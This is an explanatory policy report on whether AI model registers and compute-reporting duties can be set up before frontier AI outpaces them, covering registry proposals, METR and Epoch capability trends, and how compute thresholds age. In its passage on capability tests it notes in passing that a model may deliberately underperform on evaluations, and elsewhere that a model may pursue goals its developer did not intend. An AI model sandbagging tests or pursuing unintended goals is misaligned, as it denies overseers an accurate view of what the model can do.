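# Can AI model registration and compute reporting be set up before frontier AI outpaces them?

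## What are model registration and compute reporting, and where can they come too late?

Model registration is a legal duty to enter an AI model, or the company that developed it, in an official register. Compute reporting is a duty to tell a public authority about large AI training runs, large clusters of chips, or customers who rent computing power on that scale from a cloud provider. Both duties concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. China, the European Union and the United States had each adopted some version of these duties by 2024, but the versions differ considerably in what developers must submit and when.

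Notification and licensing come up in the same debates as registration and compute reporting. The four duties differ mainly in what officials learn and whether the developer must wait for an answer.

| Duty | What the developer or supplier must do | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter the model or its developer in a register; no permission needed | Who answers for which model, and roughly what kind of model it is |
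| Notification | Send a notice when a set event occurs, such as a model passing a compute threshold | That the event has happened, and when |
| Compute reporting | Report large training runs, clusters or cloud customers | Who has the means to build a frontier model, possibly before the model exists |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before training or releasing a model | Whatever the authority demands before it agrees |

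Only a licensing authority can refuse permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) therefore proposes reserving licences for the highest-risk work, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It suggests that governments could consider reporting requirements immediately.

None of the four duties prevents harm alone. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA (the numbers that are set in training and make the model work). Anderljung and colleagues record that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. A register entry would have identified Meta as the developer, but it would not have brought the weights back. A licence goes further because an official can hold a model back, but the official has to rely on tests, which can miss dangerous abilities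 both before and after release. All four duties also depend on developers coming forward, since a company that files nothing does not appear in the register.

### Counting training compute

Many of these duties begin at a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training a model, including later training stages where a law counts them. For a dense model, in which every parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) helps to process every token (a word or piece of a word), engineers use a rule of thumb:

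training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, give its training data as an estimated 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, or 16 trillion. The count is then

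6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Governments have used both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as the threshold at which duties start, and only the lower one covers this model. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. In a sparse model, only some of the parameters are active for each token, and the compute estimate uses only those.

A developer can also calculate the same total by multiplying the hardware's speed by its running time. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, so a cluster that sustains 10^19 FLOP per second for 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, performs 10^26 FLOP. McKernon and colleagues consider this calculation fairly easy for the developer, who knows the hardware and the running time. It is harder for outsiders. The same report lists Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the largest training run of its day, at an estimated 10^25 FLOP, which is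 consistent with the Llama count only as a rough order of magnitude. This discrepancy is a minor reason to get the number from the developer.

### The first proposals

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) made an early call for a register in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and they wanted each country to register models near and slightly above GPT-4's capability. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but keep the weights and data files. Hadfield and her coauthors suggested that in the United States a secure office within the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry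 at first, and they thought existing law might allow it to start without new legislation.

The plan gets its force from a ban on deploying unregistered models of this size or buying their services, which would give every business customer a reason to ask for proof of registration. Hadfield and colleagues present the registry as a step short of licensing, with no other substantive requirements for now. It is closer to licensing than that suggests, because their minimum penalty for a deceptive filing is de-registration, which under the ban would take the model off the market. Unlike a licensing system, though, the plan lets a developer who files honestly go ahead without waiting for approval.

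They also expected registration to show which developers were scrupulous, because those companies would comply and the ones that did not would draw attention. This seems right only if the authority has another way to notice large unregistered models.

Hadfield returned to the idea in September 2024 with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng, in the report that supplied the Llama figure above. Their proposed entry contains:

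- the developer's legal identity and contact details, and whether the model is on the market;
- whether outsiders can obtain the weights, the training data or the source code;
- the number of parameters, total and active, with the total correct to within 10%;
- the compute used in training, retraining and fine-tuning, to within 10% of an independent assessment;
- the amount of training data, to within 5%, and its types (text, images, genetic sequences and so on);
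- a high-level description of the architecture, and general information about the hardware;
- the security measures that protect the model;
- the developer's own test results and how it obtained them;
- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after release.

McKernon and colleagues deliberately left the source and copyright status of training data out of the registry, at least at first, because they expected companies to resist disclosing it strongly enough to delay or block the registry.

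Under the proposal, a developer would register a model before giving the public access to it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The proposal's reason for this schedule is that quarterly reports, which the US Department of Commerce proposed that same month, would put constant pressure on companies for little extra safety information, while entries updated only once a year or less would go stale. Related models could share a "family" entry so that developers wouldn't have to file again for every minor version. A developer would submit a full new entry when a version exceeded the family's previous maximum size, compute or data by, for instance, 20%. A model released more than two years after the family was first registered would need a new family, since by then the same amount of compute might produce a far more capable model.

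For enforcement, the report combines fines set as a share of annual turnover with a duty on customers to check that the models they use are registered. This duty might start six to twelve months after the registry opens, to give customers time to learn about it.

These texts agree on a lot, but they are not independent sources. Hadfield co-wrote both registry proposals and *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors also include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

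### From proposal to working register

Between a proposal and a register that works lie at least seven steps.

1. Legal authority. A legislature passes a statute, or an agency finds the power in an existing one.
2. Scope. Officials write down which models and developers the duty covers, in terms that a company can apply to itself. McKernon and colleagues suggest any one of several tests: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 10^14 training tokens, 10^12 active parameters, or 10^23 FLOP for models in dangerous fields such as biological weapons and cyberattack.
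3. Form and portal. The entries hold trade secrets, so the system has to withstand theft, yet customers need a public page where they can look a model up.
4. Staff. Someone has to understand a description of a model's architecture well enough to see that it is vague. Contractors might do the work sooner, but McKernon and colleagues want it inside government so that officials build up the expertise. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator who knows much less than the industry may end up serving it.
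5. First filings. Developers learn of the duty, work out whether it applies to them and submit.
6. Checking. Officials compare a filing with something other than the developer's word, through audits or site visits for example.
7. Penalties. The authority can fine a company that files late, falsely or never, and the fine survives a challenge in court.

A rule's set-up time runs from its first formal proposal to the day an authority can both receive filings and punish failures to file. If a filing portal opens before anyone can impose penalties, the set-up period continues until someone can. Some steps can overlap, especially hiring and preparing software, but little substantial work can begin before the legal authority exists.

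Lawyers call the general difficulty the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". His earlier chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) describes how this leaves some problems governed by obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. One rule that became obsolete concerned air pollution. In 1990 the US Congress graded states' duties by how far they exceeded an ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it, so the grades no longer made sense. Scholars dispute how much American rulemaking has slowed, but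 a number written into a statute can go out of date however fast agencies make rules.

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described a different dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will do; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect on city air. He advised choosing measures that can be corrected quickly and cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that nobody can estimate the cost of those corrections early on either. A register fits Collingridge's advice fairly well, since officials can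 amend a form more easily than they can undo a ban, and the filings supply some of the missing knowledge.

### Three ways of being late

The most obvious failure is that registration and reporting take too long to set up. Developers train and release models while officials are still drafting the rule, hiring staff or defending it in court, so the authority has no filings on the models that prompted the rule. Both registry proposals also set thresholds just above the best existing models, which permanently excludes those models unless their developers extend them.

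Even a register that opens on time can receive filings too late in a model's life. McKernon and colleagues ask for registration before public release, but concede that a model can do harm earlier if its developers lose control of it in testing or someone leaks or steals it. Anderljung and colleagues add that companies use models internally before release. They also note that some models may never be released because the developer prefers to sell what the model invents, and a duty tied to public release would never apply to those models. US law requires earlier registration in other industries, before clinical trials for a new drug and before manufacture for a pesticide. The argument for waiting until release is that an early filing contains less, because a developer cannot report what the model can do or how much compute fine-tuning will take until training ends. Many experimental models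 are also abandoned. Requiring a short notice at the start of training and a full entry at release would meet part of that objection, but developers would have to file twice.

Finally, the compute threshold may be out of date by the time filings arrive, so that it no longer picks out the models that matter. Algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, and McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. If officials set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the first filings arrived two years later, at that pace a model as capable as one originally at the threshold would need only 1.2 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers and users can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or better prompts, which adds nothing to its training compute. McKernon and colleagues accept that officials will have to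 keep revising the criteria.

Fixing one kind of lateness can make another worse. According to the same paper, filing during development would take much more government infrastructure and more cooperation from companies than filing at release, and both take time to secure. A lower threshold would last longer, but it would cover more developers, including small ones, and so give the same staff more entries to check. Letting an agency change the threshold without a new statute makes each revision faster, but the agency still has to notice that the old threshold no longer works. To do that, it needs information about models below the threshold, whose developers have no duty to file.

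## How far does frontier AI move while a rule is being made?

The faster models improve while a rule is delayed, the more the rule misses. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this speed by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes a task several times faster than the expert.

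METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a human, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

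*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR added that growth may have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days (about six and a half months) since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. About a month later, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the 89-day figure needs some caution.

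### The cost of a delay

If the doubling time stays constant, the growth during a delay is

growth factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | about 290 |

Suppose the best model can do one-hour tasks when a government proposes a register, and the register takes two years to set up. By the time it opens, the best model would manage 11-hour tasks if task length doubled every seven months. If it doubled every four months, the model would manage 64-hour tasks, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. Because the growth compounds, setting up the register in one year instead of two would cut those 64 hours to 8.

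Recent models have kept closer to the faster rates. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee reports that METR estimated time horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is an 18-fold rise in 14 months. However, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which implies a doubling time of between roughly five months and two months. Even the slow end is faster than the long-run trend, but over a two-year delay, time horizons would grow about 28-fold at the slow end and about 4,000-fold at the fast end.

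The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its abilities. METR had also measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and by August it had added no later model. This measure therefore cannot be used to track growth over the past few months. Waiting for such figures would delay an agency further, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation, and some important models are never evaluated.

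Critics also question what the horizon means. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar, and that the tasks cover only software. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people whose times METR used were a small, unrepresentative group. It matters here whether these faults affect the horizon's length or its growth rate. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%, but they have grown at a similar rate.

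AI may be improving faster on tidy test tasks than on ordinary work, which is a more serious problem for the delay estimates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. The length of task that its models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but they fit METR's finding that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The factors of 8 and 64 are therefore safest as estimates for well-specified technical work that a computer can mark.

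### A broader index and a changing leader

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. In September 2026 it put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At these recent rates, the best score would rise by about 28 to 30 points during a two-year delay. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's scores, puts GPT-4 at 122 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, so the two-year rise would be more than half the difference between them.

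The index has risen in a straight line since 2024, while METR's horizon has kept doubling. These findings are compatible, because a constant doubling time also becomes a straight line when Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon to compare the two measures. Both measures sped up in 2024, and the index then kept its new pace until at least September 2026. Globaia leaves open whether a jump in November was a one-off or the start of a faster rise.

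The model at the top of the index changes much more often than the slope does. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee found that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's was just over three months. Two years is about 15 times that median. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take the lead on a different index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports.

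The 15 changes of leader span 28 points, an average of less than 2 points each. Some may be measurement error, because Epoch's 90% interval for a single model such as o1 is nearly 3 points wide. Registering 15 new leading models in two years would take little paperwork, since they would produce only 15 full entries. But a rule drafted around the abilities of one leading model will probably take effect after the lead has changed many times, even if the same few companies are still building the leading models.

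None of these numbers measures danger. A model with twice the horizon is not twice as likely to help someone build a weapon. A dangerous ability can also arrive suddenly while the general score climbs at its usual pace, and Claude Mythos Preview may be an example. Marcus cites a chart by Naam on which Mythos is not far off the index's trend. Anthropic announced in April that the model could find serious software flaws on its own, and an agency watching only the general index would have had little warning of this. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 such flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing does not prove that Mythos found them all. Disclosure helps defenders make repairs, but attackers could use the same ability.

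### AI's part in AI research

This arithmetic assumes that the pace stays the same. The most direct evidence that it may not comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with METR publishing its conclusions on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the increase was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

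Doubling the pace of AI progress has the same effect on a register as doubling the time it takes to set up. When the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every four months, it grew 8-fold in a year. At twice that pace it would grow 64-fold, and at METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the pace, about 15-fold. The 64-fold and 15-fold figures assume that gains on the index still translate into longer tasks as they did earlier, which nobody can check while measurements of the longest horizons are unreliable.

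Epoch's steady trend and METR's faster one can both be right. Epoch tracks the best released model from any company, so a company that starts behind can speed up without changing the trend. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models weaken that argument, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

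The METR estimate could be too high. Anthropic's index favours tasks that are easy to check, and the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders cannot determine whether the estimate is too high, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

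A larger change would be a self-sustaining loop, in which each model speeds up work on the next so much that progress keeps accelerating without more human effort. The evidence so far suggests that this loop has not started. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was helping them mainly as an assistant, and according to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

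AI models also made modest gains in a separate METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR had six models work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, starting from an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the training speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each one-percent gain. This was one narrow task, and newer models might do better.

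Measures of individual productivity suggest larger effects, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of a whole company. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, but METR gave these answers little weight. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

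METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Companies could also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged in September 2026. Still, a government now planning a register has no good reason to count on slower progress than in 2024 and 2025.

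### Use inside the company before release

The public record of releases lags behind what developers have. Companies use models internally before releasing them, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, so a duty that begins at release can miss weeks or months of use.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation described three unreleased Anthropic models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, and METR still listed it as unreleased on 5 November. Even if training ended on the last day of July, the company had gone almost 14 weeks without releasing the model, about twice the median stay at the top of Epoch's index. At a four-month doubling time, the best models' horizon grows by about 75% in 14 weeks. The gap between internal use and release is uncertain because METR gave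 neither the day staff began using Model 2 nor a release date. The Indian Express links these unreleased models to the faster research and productivity gains that METR described.

McKernon and colleagues' proposed registry would not have required Anthropic to register Model 2 during those weeks, because the deadline is public access. That deadline is harder to define when only some outsiders have access. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release, so a rule has to specify whether giving a model to selected partners counts as release. A notice due when training ends, or when staff first use the model for their work, would avoid that question and arrive earlier.

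Voluntary disclosure filled only part of the gap. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, while Model 2 was still internal. METR could compare that report with a private version and other unpublished data only because Anthropic had agreed to give it access. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

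## Does a compute threshold still catch the right models when the rule takes effect?

Officials choose a compute threshold when they draft a rule, but the threshold only matters once developers start to file. In the meantime, algorithms can become efficient enough that models officials meant to cover fall below the threshold, while growing budgets push more models above it. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The US executive order of October 2023 set it at 10^26, as does California's 2025 law on frontier models.

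### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most detailed defence of using training compute as the threshold. Extra training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data such as the next word of a text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People also rely on it more, which makes its failures more harmful. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

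They favour it anyway, largely because officials can get the number early. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them and can estimate the compute before they start. A cloud provider can confirm the figure from its usage records without seeing the model's design or data. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold leaves out most startups and universities. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, which assume cheap chip rental and cover only the final run, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

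The alternatives to compute are harder to use as a first filter. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until its developer releases it, and parameter counts can mislead because some designs add parameters without adding capability. Capability tests are closer to what officials care about, but testers need a model to test, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result a lot. A developer can also choose flattering tests, and a model may deliberately underperform. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute thresholds, adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody has thought of. Heim and Koessler want compute to decide which models get a closer look, and test results to decide which precautions the developer must take.

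In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) expects fixed thresholds to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for anyone to know where to set them. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Researchers have often failed to predict which abilities appear at which scale, and Hooker points out that neither the EU nor the US justified its choice of threshold. The rules also left out details of how to count operations, which makes the count easier to manipulate.

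Her comparison of models is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses parameter counts, and a small model trained on enough text can still use a lot of compute. But the direction of the trend is clear, and Heim and Koessler accept it too.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a threshold is for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a rule restricting how companies deploy models would need careful cost-benefit analysis, whereas a registration rule that covers too much only makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This is a good answer to the worry about harmless models above the threshold, but it doesn't address dangerous models below it, which never get a closer look. How serious that gap becomes depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls.

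### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a capability needs C FLOP of training compute today, and improvements in algorithmic efficiency divide that amount by g every year. After one year it needs C ÷ g, after two years C ÷ g², and in general

compute needed after t years = C ÷ g^t

For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start, the formula gives:

| Yearly factor g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall tenfold |
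|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |

The last column comes from solving g^t = 10, which gives t = log 10 ÷ log g. If a government proposes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and takes two years to set up its register, a developer at g = 3 will by then need only about a ninth of that compute to match what took 10^26 FLOP when the threshold was proposed. At g = 6 the developer will need about one thirty-sixth, which is below even the EU's lower threshold.

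Estimates of g vary widely. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a factor of about 3 a year, taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives a range of 2 to 6. The halving time of eight to nine months that McKernon and colleagues cited corresponds to 2.5 to 2.8. Over two years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 if g is 2 and by a factor of 36 if g is 6, a ninefold difference.

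Part of the uncertainty is over what "a given capability" means. Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use, or whether to apply it before or after a developer has refined the model. Loss changes smoothly but is a poor guide to practical use, while benchmark scores are a better guide but can jump suddenly.

All these estimates also predate METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That finding covers every source of improvement at one company, so it cannot be converted directly into a new g. But if efficiency gains came twice as fast, g would be squared, so a factor of 3 would become 9, and after two years the capability would need only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

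Registering large training runs would probably do little to slow this process or even reveal it, because much of the research uses very little compute. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind the pre-training of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took negligible compute to develop. Roughly half of the 36 would have been possible even if a government had capped total operations at the amount that trained GPT-2, a model from 2019. He counted only the experiments in the published papers, so the real amounts were higher, but researchers under a cap would also have tried harder to use less compute.

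A model with the same capability may become less dangerous over time, for example if defenders repair the software flaws it could exploit or institutions get better at handling attacks. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the growth in efficiency as an upper limit on how fast a threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same level of risk. An agency that relies on this argument needs evidence that defences have improved.

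### More models over the same line

Growing budgets cause the opposite error. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues put the growth for frontier models at four to five times a year. At fourfold annual growth, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold will cross it in 20 months. The computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips also doubles roughly every two years, so a $70 million run would cost about $35 million two years later.

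These thresholds covered few models at first. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful of others above that level, and no developer had reported a model above 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the US order the month before, so if the estimate is right, no company released a model above the order's general threshold while the order was in force. However, the duty to report also covered planned training runs.

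The number is now likely to rise quickly. Epoch AI's median projection has around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A separate forecast from 2025, also made by extrapolating trends in a database of models, looks ahead to the end of 2028:

| Models covered | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
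| Above 10^26 FLOP, by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The two forecasts are compatible. Steady growth between Epoch AI's two dates would give a little over 100 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, well inside the other forecast's interval. Both may be too low, since a database of notable models leaves out many ordinary ones. Epoch AI warns that this undercount will grow as frontier models move further above the threshold.

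Even counting existing models involves guesswork, because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI identified candidates above 10^25 FLOP by looking for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest model known to have passed that threshold. This method becomes less reliable as efficiency improves, because a newer model can match the original GPT-4 with much less compute.

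Catching too many models matters more when the duties are heavier. A register could easily hold 165 short entries, but the AI Act requires the developer of each model presumed to pose systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. That would be expensive for a small company that barely crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend higher thresholds for stricter duties, which suggests that a register can have a lower threshold than a licence.

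A single compute threshold can be too low and too high at the same time. Suppose a government sets it at 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest training run that day. If compute budgets grow fourfold each year, the largest run two years later uses 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 16 times the threshold, and the rule covers many models that nobody would call leading. But if the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold each year (g = 3), a model can by then match the original frontier with only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and go unregistered. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the models that aren't leading, but it would also let more models that match or exceed the original frontier go unregistered.

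### Compute spent after pre-training

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the general-purpose models they knew of. Many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring every version would be a burden. But Heim and Koessler also report that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At g = 3, that equals about 18 to 33 months of efficiency progress.

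The advice to count only pre-training compute is less sound now because developers build reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Barnett noted in 2025 that companies were using more compute for this, and that the share of compute used after pre-training might not stay small. As that share grows, a count that stops at pre-training misses more of the total. The preamble to the AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California's definition also covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These broader counts are harder to produce, but they fit current practice better.

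Distillation is harder to account for. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so some of the small model's ability comes from compute that went into the larger model, and its own total can be far lower than the compute needed to create that ability. An official would understand the small model's entry better by knowing which larger model supplied the training data, as well as the FLOP count.

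Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model. A model can often answer better if it works on a problem for longer, or produces many attempts and selects one. Like better prompts, this adds nothing to the training total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that heavy use of inference could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. With today's techniques, however, gains from extra inference tend to level off, and according to the same paper, a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times more of it. A model's training therefore still limits what it can do, but officials cannot determine its full ability from its training compute.

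Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that almost all laws on frontier AI assume companies make progress by pre-training ever larger models, which lets officials watch a few rich companies. If companies turn to other methods, more of them could reach the frontier, and officials would no longer know where to look. He relies partly on reports that leading companies were disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, and he acknowledges that others dispute this. If he is right, the forecasts above could also be too high, since they assume that training runs keep growing.

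The latest comparison, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), covers only the AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's non-statutory code for frontier AI. It found in September 2026 that none of them attaches a duty to inference. The AI Act does require developers to report serious incidents, including those that happen while people are using a model, but no amount of inference compute brings a model under the Act's stricter duties.

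If the threshold also counted inference, it would depend on how people use the model, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out. A developer can report a total once a training run ends, but one customer may then use the model for short questions while another runs it for days on a single problem. To enforce the threshold, officials or cloud providers would have to monitor that use, which raises privacy problems that counting training runs mostly avoids. Ansari finds that companies already run the basic technology for 15 of the 20 inference controls he reviews, but he rates none of them as adequate against a well-resourced state operating the model itself.

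A register can collect some of this information without a new threshold. McKernon and colleagues propose that each entry include the developer's test results and how it obtained them. If developers also had to report the inference compute used in each test, officials could see how much a model improves with more.

### Ways to move the threshold

Governments can change the number, tie it to the frontier, or use a different test altogether. Each option requires different knowledge.

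| Option | What the regulator needs to know | How the coverage changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending a fixed number (EU) | How fast efficiency and budgets are growing, and which models the rule is for | The Commission adopts an act; Parliament and Council then have three to six months to object |
| Yearly review (California) | The same, once a year | A state department advises and the legislature passes a bill, which probably takes about a year |
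| Threshold relative to the largest training run | The compute used in that run, wherever it took place | Automatically, with each new record |
| Percentile of the year's models | Figures for all the year's models, including those below the threshold | Automatically, each year |
| Capability test | Test results for models the regulator already knows about | Model by model |
| Revenue test | Company accounts | With each year's accounts |

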